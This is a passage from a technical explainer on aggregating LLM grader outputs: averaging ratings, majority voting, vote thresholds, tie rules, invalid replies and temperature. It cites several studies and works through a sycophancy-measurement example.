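Rounding the mean to a whole number removes most of its advantage, which suggests that the fractions matter. Both responses had the same most probable rating on 17% of the RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. The mean was right on 72% and 69% of those tied pairs, compared with the 50% earned by giving ties half credit. Multiplying the tie rates by the extra accuracy gives gains of 3.7 and 6.7 points, close to the 4.0 and 7.1 in the table. The methods performed about equally well on the remaining pairs.

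A finer scale can partly substitute for the mean. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's rounded mean ratings tied on only 3% of pairs and were 86.5% accurate, about the same as the full mean. The accuracy of the most probable rating fell to 81.7%.

The median's one advantage is that it resists outliers. Ratings of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1 have a median of 8 and a mean of 6.6. That helps if the 1 came from a garbled reply by the grader, but if the grader would give the same answer a 1 on a fifth of its calls, the median discards a useful warning. Wang and colleagues found that lowering each mean by a measure of the ratings' downward spread slightly improved accuracy, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. Low ratings therefore seem to be informative, and a team can deal with garbled replies before averaging.

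Newer models show the same advantage for the mean. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on scales ending at 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100. In most usable runs, the expected rating correlated better with human ratings than the most probable rating did. Each scale was best for at least one combination of model and dataset.

### Why explanations narrow the distribution

When the grader explained its rating first, the mean's advantage on RewardBench fell to 2.3 points for GPT-4o and 3.1 for Llama. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sharpening. Before the grader writes anything, the probabilities of the ratings reflect every assessment it might reach. Once it has written that the reply apologises too much but keeps Canberra as its answer, a rating of 3 no longer fits the text. The probabilities then concentrate around one value, so the mean and the most probable rating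 nearly coincide, and the uncertainty is now in which explanation the grader writes.

For single ratings scored by the mean, dropping the explanation raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across the four graders. Each grader wrote only one explanation, which weakens this result as evidence against explanations. By contrast, *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) found that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings consistently improved their correlation with human ratings. A team that wants explanations can have the grader write several and average the ratings that follow, though Wang and colleagues did not try this.

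### Eight explained ratings per response

Lail and Markham tested averaged ratings on 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Each item has a question and four responses, one of which is correct. For each rating, the grader wrote a short explanation and then rated one response from 1 to 10, at $T = 1$. An item counted as correct only if the correct response's mean rating was higher than each of the other three.

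| Grader | 1 rating | 2 ratings | 3 ratings | 5 ratings | 8 ratings | Cost of 8, relative to one GPT-5.4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

GPT-5.4 gained 9.8 points, and the smaller models gained 14.4 and 19.1. For all three, just under 70% of the gain came with the first three ratings. Eight ratings from nano were about as accurate as one from GPT-5.4, at 40% of the cost. Eight from mini were 7.5 points more accurate than one from GPT-5.4 and cost a fifth more.

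Lail and Markham requested all eight ratings in one call and paid for the input once, so eight ratings cost only five times as much as one. This ratio implies that the input made up about 43% of the price of a single rating, and that three ratings would cost about 2.1 times as much as one. The saving would be larger for conversations longer than the RewardBench 2 items, which average only 576 tokens.

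Claude Sonnet 4.6 also improved, from 72.3% to 82.7%, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 84.8% with eight ratings, at 1.3 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 rating. The best result was 85.8%, from Haiku with eight ratings and one extra sentence in the prompt describing what mattered for that kind of question. Lail and Markham present this as a gain of 13.5 points over their baseline, a single Sonnet rating without the extra sentence, so the figure also includes the effects of changing the model and the prompt. With GPT-5.4 throughout, the extra sentence and averaging together gained 11.9 points.

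### How much of the gain comes from ties?

The scoring rule makes single ratings look worse than they are. When GPT-5.4 rated each response once, 20.4% of items ended in a tie and counted as wrong. With eight ratings, only 4.5% did. If a tie means that two or more responses shared the top score, the results divide as follows:

| | One rating | Eight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response alone on top | 71.7% | 81.5% |
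| Tie | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Wrong response alone on top | 7.9% | 14.0% |

Averaging broke most of the ties, but often in favor of a wrong response, so the share of items with a wrong response alone on top nearly doubled. If ties earned half credit instead of none, the score would be 81.9% with one rating and 83.8% with eight, and the gain would fall from 9.8 points to 1.9. Half credit probably understates the gain, because it matches random guessing only if every tie is between the correct response and one other. Some ties must have involved more responses or left out the correct one. With a third of a point per tie, the gain would be 4.5 points.

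Two other figures suggest that much of the gain comes from breaking ties. Ratings of the same response had an average standard deviation of only about 0.3 points, so a single rating was seldom far from the expected one. An occasional different rating is enough to break a tie, and averaging eight ratings raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% even at $T = 0$, where repeated ratings should hardly differ.

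Averaging still helped when Wang and colleagues scored more fairly, by giving half credit for ties. The gains were 4.0 points for GPT-4o and 7.1 for Llama without explanations, and 2.3 and 3.1 with them. The fractions in a mean favour the better response more often than chance would. For choosing between responses, a gain of a few points is more realistic than ten, and weaker graders gain most.

Breaking ties is useful when a program must pick one response. It does not help the customer-service team if the team wants only the average rating over 200 prompts. Repeating the ratings improves that average only by reducing its standard error, and the team may do better to use the calls to rate more prompts.

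### Sending hard cases to a stronger grader

Lail and Markham tested three schemes that use the spread of mini's ratings to decide when to bring in the full GPT-5.4, and they recommend none of them. They tried these schemes because averaging the same number of ratings for every response seems wasteful when most responses get the same rating each time.

- **Replacing uncertain scores.** If mini's ratings of a response varied by more than a set threshold, the full model's mean replaced mini's. Replacing some of the four scores rarely changed which response came first, so moderate thresholds cost more and gained little.
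- **Blending the two models' scores**, with more weight on the full model where mini varied more. This reached 83.2% on the data used to tune it but 80.2% on items held back for testing, at 6.1 times the baseline cost. Eight ratings from the full model alone reached 81.5% at 5.0 times the cost.
- **Varying the number of full-model ratings.** With a limit of two per response on average, accuracy on the held-back items was 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Eight ratings from mini reached 79.2% at 1.2 times.

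The held-out set had only about 340 items, so the last two accuracies are uncertain by four to five points either way. The blend may be no worse than the full model alone, but it costs more and there is no sign that it is better.

The schemes relied on the spread of an item's ratings, which is a weak signal of error. About 60% of the time, an item the grader got wrong has a larger spread than an item it got right, compared with 50% by chance. Spread reveals the grader's noise but not its bias, so a routing rule based on spread would have left reply C to the cheap model because its ratings were nearly identical.

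Showing the grader an example with a rating already attached raised the accuracy of single ratings by one or two points but made no difference when eight ratings were averaged. The extra sentence about what mattered still added 2.1 points for GPT-5.4 with eight ratings. It barely changed the spread of the ratings, so it probably improved the expected ratings.

### Replies without a valid rating

Some calls return no usable rating, and the rule for handling them can matter more than the choice of $k$. Wang and colleagues recorded the lowest rating, 1, when they could not find a verdict. Seven ratings of 8 and one such default average 7.1 instead of 8. At $\sigma = 0.6$, that shift is about four times the standard error.

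Lail and Markham retried an invalid reply up to three times. Retrying leaves failed calls out of the average, which biases it only if failures are related to quality. For instance, a grader might sometimes refuse to rate an abusive reply, and the average would then cover only the calls in which it judged the reply acceptable enough to rate. The content filter on the service used in the study also blocked some items altogether, and which items it blocked depended on the prompt. Lail and Markham recalculated the main results on the 1,710 items completed under every version of the prompt, and no accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. A team can run the same check and report the failure rate for each model under test.

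A reply can also pass the validity check but yield the wrong number. For example, a program that takes the last whole number in the text reads "8/10" as 10. Lail and Markham's prompt forbids any text after the rating, which makes this error unlikely with a capable grader, but a sample of the raw replies is still worth reading.

### Treating ratings as numbers

A mean treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. But ratings may be only ordinal, meaning that a higher one is better but the distances between them have no fixed size. If one reply always receives a 6, and another receives a 4 on half of the calls and an 8 on the other half, both have a mean of 6. If quality grew with the square of the rating, making the upper steps larger, the second reply would be better on average (40 against 36). If quality grew with the square root, the first would be better (2.45 against 2.41).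 Wang and colleagues note that stretching the scale in this way can change any comparison based on means, but not comparisons of medians or most common ratings.

The problem arises only when the two replies' cumulative rating distributions cross. If one reply is at least as likely as the other to receive a 2 or more, a 3 or more, and so on up the scale, its mean is at least as high, however unequal the steps between ratings are.

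For the other cases, the team can compare two replies using only the order of their ratings. It can pair each rating of the first reply with each rating of the second, then subtract the share of pairings that the second reply wins from the share that the first wins. Wang and colleagues tested this method on the full distributions. With GPT-4o, it was right on 87.8% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 88.0% for the mean. With Llama, it was right on 78.9%, compared with 79.3% for the mean. Taking the mean, which treats the ratings as numbers, therefore did no visible harm in this test.

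An average over many prompts is harder to defend this way, because a model that is usually mediocre can have the same mean as one that alternates between excellent and terrible. When the terrible replies are the concern, as with sycophancy, the team can also report the share of ratings below a fixed threshold, which turns each rating into a yes/no verdict.

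## How should yes/no verdicts be combined?

When the customer-service team asks whether a reply gave in, each call returns a yes or a no. The team can combine repeated verdicts by reporting the share of the $k$ calls that returned "yes". This share is a mean with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$, where $p$ is the probability that a call returns "yes". Or the team can take a majority vote and record a single verdict for each reply. More calls tend to bring the share closer to $p$, but they can make the majority vote less accurate.

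### The accuracy of a majority

Let $q$ be the chance that one verdict on a particular reply matches the reference label. For an odd number of independent verdicts $k$, the chance that the majority matches it is

$$P_k(q) = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, q^j (1-q)^{k-j}$$

With three verdicts and $q = 0.7$, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.49 × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

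| $q$ | 1 verdict | 3 verdicts | 5 verdicts | 9 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Majority voting makes the grader's more likely verdict even more likely, whether or not it is correct. If each call is correct with probability $q = 0.3$, the majority of nine calls is correct with probability of only about 0.1. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that this is Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century. As a jury grows, its majority verdict converges on the truth if jurors are right more often than chance, and on the error if they are right less often. Halving the distance between $q$ and one half roughly quadruples the number of votes needed for the same confidence.

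The $q$ in the formula applies to one reply, and using the grader's overall accuracy instead can give a badly wrong forecast. The table below compares three invented graders, each of which gives the right verdict 70% of the time when asked once.

| | 1 verdict | 3 verdicts | 9 verdicts | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader X: $q = 0.7$ on every reply | 70% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 100% |
| Grader Y: always right on 70% of replies, always wrong on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
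| Grader Z: always right on half of replies, $q = 0.4$ on the rest | 70% | 67.6% | 63.3% | 50% |

Let $q$ be the chance that a single verdict on a given reply is correct. With unlimited votes, the accuracy of the majority verdict equals the share of replies with $q$ above one half, plus half the share with $q$ at exactly one half. Yagubyan's vote-count curve compared the majority of a few votes with the majority of 50. It used no reference labels, so it cannot show whether $q$ is above or below one half.

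Two verdicts per reply are enough for a useful test of whether voting will improve accuracy. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) proves that a majority vote of three must beat a single verdict if pairs with exactly one correct verdict are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones. Grader X passes, with 42% of pairs split and 9% both wrong. Grader Z fails, with 24% split and 18% both wrong. Voting may still help a grader that fails, but the two verdicts cannot guarantee it.

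The disagreement rate also limits how much voting can change accuracy. Three votes change the accuracy on one reply by $q(1-q)(2q-1)$, and two verdicts disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, so the average change over all replies cannot exceed half the disagreement rate. The team can measure that rate without reference labels. If two gradings differ on only 2% of replies, three votes can add at most one percentage point of accuracy.

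Liu tested this on two yes/no tasks, deciding whether two questions are duplicates and whether a sentence answers a question. Neither task assesses model outputs, but the verdicts have the same form. Of three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B was the most accurate and gained almost nothing from voting. In one setting its two calls disagreed on about 0.6% of items, which limits the gain to about 0.3 points before allowing for sampling error. In two settings where verdicts were much more random, the test guaranteed a gain of at least 0.7 points, and a third call produced gains of 3.2 and 4.7 points. Voting also reversed one ranking, since Phi-4-mini was 0.9 points behind Llama 3.1-8B with one call and 1.0 ahead with five. A team choosing between graders should therefore compare them at the number of votes it plans to use.

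### Three runs on news summaries

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier measured how consistent yes/no verdicts were and what effect voting had. They used SummaC, a collection of about 5,200 news summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the source article. Three open models graded every summary three times at $T = 0.6$, returning only a 0 or a 1.

They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, but it works for any number of runs. They measured correctness with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones. A grader that always gives the same answer scores 50%, however common that answer is.

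| | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy, single run | 59.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Balanced accuracy, majority of three | 61.4% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Balanced accuracy, no sampling | 58.4% | 69.3% | 79.2% |

The majority verdict was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than an average single run, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen it also beat the best of the three runs. These gains are small compared with how often the runs disagreed. If about half of Llama's verdicts were "inconsistent", an alpha of 0.33 means that two runs disagreed on about a third of the summaries. Taking the majority of three runs could then in principle have added up to about 17 points. It added 2.3, so much of the disagreement must have been on summaries where $q$ was close to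 or below one half.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but the evidence for that is weaker. The losses relative to a single run were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, no larger than the standard deviation between runs. Greedy decoding does clearly remove the gain from voting, because repeated calls return the same verdict.

Adding ten worked examples to the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or doing both changed each alpha by less than 0.02 and each majority accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The graders were less consistent on MT-Bench comparisons, where the alphas were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56.

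### Nine runs on agent tasks

Voting can help more, but also do more harm, when the material is longer and harder. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 yes/no checks on the work of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Each check tests whether the work meets one requirement, such as reading a file before editing it. Some checks cover research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens, and others cover the complete logs of coding agents, which average about 49,000. Two groups of people independently labelled every check and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

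For the voting experiment, six graders assessed a fifth of the checks nine times at $T = 1$. On research reports, no number of votes added more than 1.2 points to any grader's balanced accuracy. The changes were larger on the coding logs:

| Change from a single verdict, in points | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
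| 3 votes | +3.3 | +2.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 5 votes | +4.3 | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 7 votes | +4.5 | +3.0 | +2.1 | +2.1 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| 9 votes | +4.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.8 | +0.6 | −3.6 |

Peng and colleagues recommend starting with three to five votes, since most of the improvement comes by then. The differences between neighbouring rows are too small to interpret, because the coding part of the experiment had only roughly 170 checks, of which perhaps 30 should fail. The score averages balanced accuracy over four categories of requirement, so in the smallest category, one verdict on a check that should fail could move the overall score by about four points.

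To explain GPT-OSS-120B's decline, they estimated $q$ for each coding check as the share of the nine verdicts that matched the human label. The estimate was above one half for 80.2% of the checks, and majority votes on those checks quickly approached 100% accuracy. For the other 19.8%, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5%, a majority of five 4.4%, and a majority of nine never.

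The last figure follows from the definition of the groups. A check belongs to the lower group if at most four of its nine verdicts were right, meaning the majority was wrong. The nine-vote result would therefore be 0% in this group and 100% in the other for any grader. The results for three, five and seven votes come from the same nine runs, so they are biased toward those values too. Some checks are also in the wrong group by chance. For example, a check with a true $q$ of 0.55 has a 38% chance of falling in the lower group.

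A cleaner test would use one set of runs to sort the checks and another to count votes. Even so, the 10.5% is hard to explain by chance alone. If the grader had roughly even odds of being right on most of these checks and was wrong more often through bad luck, single verdicts would have been right nearly 40% of the time. The grader was probably wrong almost every time on most of them.

The gains can also disappear. In a test of legal-document understanding, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) drew three verdicts at a time from twelve answers to the same prompt. Across four models and 30 items, voting changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points, because it overturned correct answers about as often as it fixed wrong ones.

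### The share of "yes" and the share of flagged replies

Voting also changes what the team measures. Suppose the model under test produces 100 replies and the grader answers "yes, it gave in" with probability 0.3 on each of them. The average share of "yes" verdicts is 30% for any number of verdicts per reply, $k$, but a majority of five flags about 16 of the 100 replies, and a majority of nine flags about 10. A report that "10% of replies gave in" therefore means little without the number of votes.

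The same effect exaggerates differences between models. If one model's replies all have $p = 0.4$ and another's all have $p = 0.6$, their shares of "yes" verdicts differ by 20 points. Taking the majority of nine verdicts on each reply gives scores of 26.7% and 73.3%, a gap of about 47 points. Majority voting doesn't change the result for replies with $p$ at 0 or 1, so the size of the exaggeration depends on how many replies are borderline.

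The share is the right number when the team wants the grader's average tendency, for instance to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. It doesn't depend on $k$, and even one verdict per reply estimates it without bias. Voting is right for decisions about individual replies, such as whether to remove one from a training set or send it to a person.

Whether the share or the majority of nine is closer to the true rate of giving in depends on how experts would judge the replies. If they agree that none of the 100 replies gave in, then $q$ is 0.7 on each, the true rate is zero, and the majority is closer. If they agree that all 100 gave in, the share is closer. If they would split 30 to 70 on each reply, the share describes their opinion better than any vote.

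A grader that answers before explaining can supply both numbers in one call. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell "yes" and divide by the total for "yes" and "no":

$$p = \frac{P(\text{yes tokens})}{P(\text{yes tokens}) + P(\text{no tokens})}$$

Sampling a verdict reduces this number to a "yes" or "no". Averaging $p$ over the replies gives the expected share of "yes", and checking whether each $p$ exceeds one half gives the verdict that a majority vote would reach with unlimited samples. If the grader explains first, the team still has to sample several explanations, as with ratings.

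### Thresholds other than a majority

Nothing obliges the team to flag a reply at three votes out of five. If it flags a reply that receives at least $m$ "yes" votes, the chance of a flag is the same binomial sum, starting at $m$ and with $p$ in place of $q$:

| "Yes" votes required, out of 5 | Chance of a flag at $p = 0.3$ | Chance of a flag at $p = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 47% | 97% |
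| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 3% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 17% |

A lower threshold catches more of the replies that gave in but also flags more that did not. The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and on how common the problem is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies gave in and have $p = 0.7$, and the other 900 held firm and have $p = 0.3$. Requiring three of five votes catches 84 of the 100, with 147 false alarms. Requiring two catches 13 more but adds 278 false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than 21 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring four removes 119 of the false alarms but misses another 31 replies, so it is better only if a miss is less than about 4 times as bad. The simple majority is best between those ratios.

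In general, let $b$ be the share of replies that gave in, with $p = p_1$ for those replies and $p = p_0$ for the others. A reply with $s$ "yes" votes is worth flagging if

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{k-s} > \frac{(1-b)\,c_{\text{false alarm}}}{b\,c_{\text{miss}}}$$

where the two $c$ terms are the costs. Real replies do not have just two values of $p$, so the team should check the rule on labelled replies. A rule that flags on any single "yes" needs particular care, because rare errors accumulate. If a harmless reply has $p = 0.05$, at least one of five calls flags it 23% of the time, and at least one of twenty flags it 64% of the time.

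Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a case where it helped to reject items on fewer than half the votes. They had 14 models assess feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by students. Most of the graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because most graders were so lenient, a majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four "invalid" votes were enough to reject an item, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

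With a threshold of four votes, the estimated share of valid feedback differed from the human figure by at most 2.8 points across six models, compared with 4.8 for majority voting. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose that threshold, so the 2.8 points may be optimistic for new data. The votes came from 14 different models, and *SLMJury* (2026) explains that such panels gain less as their graders' errors become more correlated. Repeated calls to one grader would not have revealed an invalid item that the grader always accepts.

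A stricter threshold can also apply to both answers, so that the team records a verdict only when enough votes agree and otherwise records none. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) describes such rules by their yield, the share of items that receive a verdict, and their trust, the chance that a recorded verdict is correct. With five votes and $q = 0.7$ on every reply, the trade-off is steep:

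| Votes that must agree, out of 5 | Yield | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 84% |
| 4 | 56% | 94% |
| 5 | 17% | 99% |

For a reply with $q = 0.3$, trust under the unanimous rule is about 1%. Unanimity is therefore good evidence only if the grader is rarely consistently wrong.

### Ties

Yes/no votes should be odd in number, because an even number can tie, and if a coin flip decides ties, the extra vote adds no accuracy. With four votes and $q = 0.7$, the majority is right 65.2% of the time and the votes tie 26.5% of the time. The coin flip decides half of those ties correctly, so the total is 78.4%, the same as for three votes. Liu proves that $k$ votes are as accurate as $k - 1$ for every even $k$. The fourth vote matters only when it turns a 2 to 1 majority into a tie, and a majority broken this way is equally likely to have been right or wrong, so replacing it with a coin flip makes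 no difference on average.

If every tie among four verdicts counts as "yes", two "yes" verdicts are enough to flag a reply. This rule flags a reply with $p = 0.3$ about 35% of the time, while a strict majority would flag it only 8% of the time. Writing "at least half" instead of "more than half" in a program can therefore roughly quadruple the number of flags. Panels of different graders can also tie. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, the best pair of graders disagreed on 11.1% of the items, and a third grader had to decide them.

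When a grader chooses between two responses, an even number of calls can still be useful because each response can come first equally often. If a grader always prefers the response it sees first, three calls in the orders AB, BA and AB produce a 2 to 1 win for A. Four calls, two in each order, produce a tie, which correctly shows that the grader has no preference between the responses themselves.

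Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* how much can then depend on the tie rule. Their graders chose the better of two responses to each of 40 questions. Each vote combined four calls, which used two wordings of the prompt, each with the responses in both orders. Under the strict rule, a response won only if more calls favored it than any other outcome; otherwise there was no decision. Under the alternative rule, a fair coin settled any 2 to 2 split between the responses. The researchers applied both rules to the same recorded votes, 320 at each temperature.

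When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, the share of 2 to 2 ties rose from 19.06% to 38.75%. The estimated effect on accuracy depended on the rule:

| Qwen3.6-27B, change from $T = 1$ to $T = 0$ | Strict rule | Coin for 2 to 2 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in points | −1.88 | +7.97 |
| 95% interval | −14.4 to +10.7 | −0.9 to +16.8 |

The coin adds half of the ties to the accuracy, so the two estimates differ by half of the increase in ties, or 9.84 points. Each estimate's interval includes zero, so these votes alone are not enough to tell whether the lower temperature helped or hurt. The interval for the difference between the estimates, 1.7 to 18.0 points, excludes zero, and the difference appeared again on new calls and new questions. For Gemma4-31B, ties rose only from 6.88% to 7.81%, and the choice of rule changed the estimate by about half a point.

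Most of Qwen's ties came from position. In 905 of the 929 ties that Feng and colleagues collected at $T = 0$, all four calls chose the response shown first. They also give an example in which position alone changes the score. If a grader picks the correct response 60% of the time in either order, a balanced vote of four is right 47.5% of the time under the strict rule and 64.8% with the coin. If the grader instead picks the correct response every time when it comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second, the average is still 60%, but the vote's accuracy falls to 36% under the strict rule and rises to 68% with the coin.

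When a tie leaves no decision, the team has to decide how bad that is compared with a wrong decision. Feng and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong decision and $c$ to a missing one. Under the strict rule, the lower temperature reduced Qwen's wrong decisions by 12.8 points and increased its missing decisions by 14.7. The estimated total penalty fell as long as $c$ was below 0.87, but the reduction is statistically secure only below about 0.17. The lower temperature would suit a team that can easily send undecided pairs to a person, but not one that needs a winner for every pair.

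### "Unsure" and invalid replies

Some prompts allow the grader to answer "unsure", so the team must also decide how to count those verdicts. Suppose ten verdicts consist of four "yes", one "no" and five "unsure". Leaving out the unsure verdicts gives a score of 80%, counting each as one half gives 65%, and counting them as "no" gives 40%.

Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, describes problems with the first two conventions when a grader checks the separate statements in a reply. If the score leaves out "unsure", a grader that returns only "yes" and "unsure" gives a perfect score, and one that returns only "unsure" gives no score. Counting "unsure" as one half avoids both problems but treats a nearly confirmed statement the same as a barely supported one. If the team calls the grader repeatedly, it can instead require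 a yes or a no each time and use the split between the votes to measure uncertainty. If "unsure" has a separate meaning, such as missing evidence, reporting its share separately is safer.

Missing or unreadable verdicts need a rule too, and a voting program may contain one that nobody chose. In Jain and colleagues' study, 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unreadable. Their majority rule accepted feedback only if at least eight of the 14 graders called it valid, so every missing verdict counted against the feedback. The largest error was 14.8 points. After they repaired the labels and reduced the missing share to 3.5%, the error fell to 4.8 points with the same graders and the same rule. The results of the rule based on four "invalid" votes hardly changed, because a missing verdict does not count toward a rejection and most of the feedback was valid.

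Peng and colleagues gave each unreadable reply a random label and counted it. This favours neither answer, but it pulls a grader's measured accuracy toward 50%, so the score mixes poor judgement with poor formatting. Feng and colleagues treated invalid output as a separate outcome that counts in the vote but cannot win it, which keeps the invalid replies visible. This mattered in one of their tests, where 82% of Claude Haiku's replies on JudgeBench were invalid. If they had dropped those replies, the votes would have rested on fewer than a fifth of the calls.

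## What temperature should the grader use?

Averaging and voting both estimate something about the distribution from which the grader draws its verdicts, and the temperature changes that distribution. Suppose that at $T = 1$ the grader gives a reply a 7, an 8 or a 9 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing every logit by $T$ has the same effect as raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

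$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 before rescaling.

| | $T = 0$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 7 | 1 | 0.658 | 0.5 | 0.415 |
| Probability of an 8 | 0 | 0.237 | 0.3 | 0.322 |
| Probability of a 9 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.2 | 0.263 |
| Mean | 7.00 | 7.45 | 7.70 | 7.85 |
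| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Lowering the temperature reduces the spread, but it also pulls the mean toward the most likely rating, which here is the lowest of the three. At $T = 0$ every call returns a 7, so repeated calls can't show that half of the probability lies on higher ratings. The mean stays the same only if the distribution is balanced. For example, if an 8 had a probability of 0.5, and a 7 and a 9 had 0.25 each, the mean would be 8 at every temperature.

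The team could also get the distribution for $T = 0.5$ by making two calls at $T = 1$ and keeping the rating only if both calls return the same one, because the chance that both return rating $i$ is $p_i^2$. A temperature of 0.2 is equivalent to requiring five matching calls. A low temperature therefore works like the unanimity rule for votes.

If the target is the expected rating at $T = 1$, which is 7.70, the typical error of an average combines the shift in the mean with the remaining noise:

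| Ratings averaged | $T = 0$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

With one call, the temperature hardly matters. With five or more, $T = 1$ is best, because averaging reduces noise but not the shift caused by a lower temperature. However, the mean of 7.70 may not be closer to human opinion than the 7 from greedy decoding, since experts might also give the reply a 7. The main evidence for using the mean, from Wang and colleagues, comes from a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

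When a grader gives a yes/no verdict without an explanation, temperature changes the share of "yes" verdicts but never which answer is more likely. If the probability of "yes" is $p = 0.3$ for every reply at $T = 1$, the share is 30% at $T = 1$, 16% at $T = 0.5$ and zero at $T = 0$. A team that graded last month's model at $T = 1$ and this month's at $T = 0$ could report that sycophancy had vanished even though the model had not changed.

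### Greedy decoding after an explanation

When the grader writes an explanation before its verdict, the temperature also applies to every token of the explanation, and greedy decoding may return a verdict that most sampled calls would not. Suppose the grader can begin its explanation of the hedged reply about Canberra in three ways, which differ in their first token. With probability 0.4 it begins with the reply's long apology, and then always concludes that the model gave in. With probability 0.3 it begins with the sentence that names Canberra, and with probability 0.3 with the reply's overall accuracy, and in both cases it concludes "no, it held firm". Greedy decoding would always begin with the apology and conclude that the model gave in, while 60% of calls sampled at temperature 1 would conclude that it held firm.

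At $T = 1$, 60% of calls return "no". Greedy decoding always picks the most likely opening, the apology, and returns "yes". As the temperature falls, the probability of "yes" rises gradually, reaching 47% at $T = 0.5$ and 61% at $T = 0.25$, so the majority verdict changes from "no" to "yes" between those two temperatures.

When a grader writes an explanation before its verdict, a single call at $T = 0$ can't replace a vote among calls at $T = 1$. Greedy decoding produces only one explanation, and even the most likely explanation can lead to the less common verdict if the more common one is spread across several explanations. Greedy decoding may also miss the most likely explanation, because it picks the most likely token at each step.

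### Does a lower temperature reduce the variance of the metric?

Miller argues against lowering the temperature to make a benchmark score less noisy, because this may only turn variance that repeating the questions can reduce into variance that it cannot. His example is a set of true/false questions, each answered with a single token. At $T = 1$, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At $T = 0$, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if it was below.

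| | Variance between questions | Variance within a question | Standard error, 100 questions, one answer each | Standard error, unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 1/12 | 1/6 | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |
| $T = 0$ | 1/4 | 0 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |

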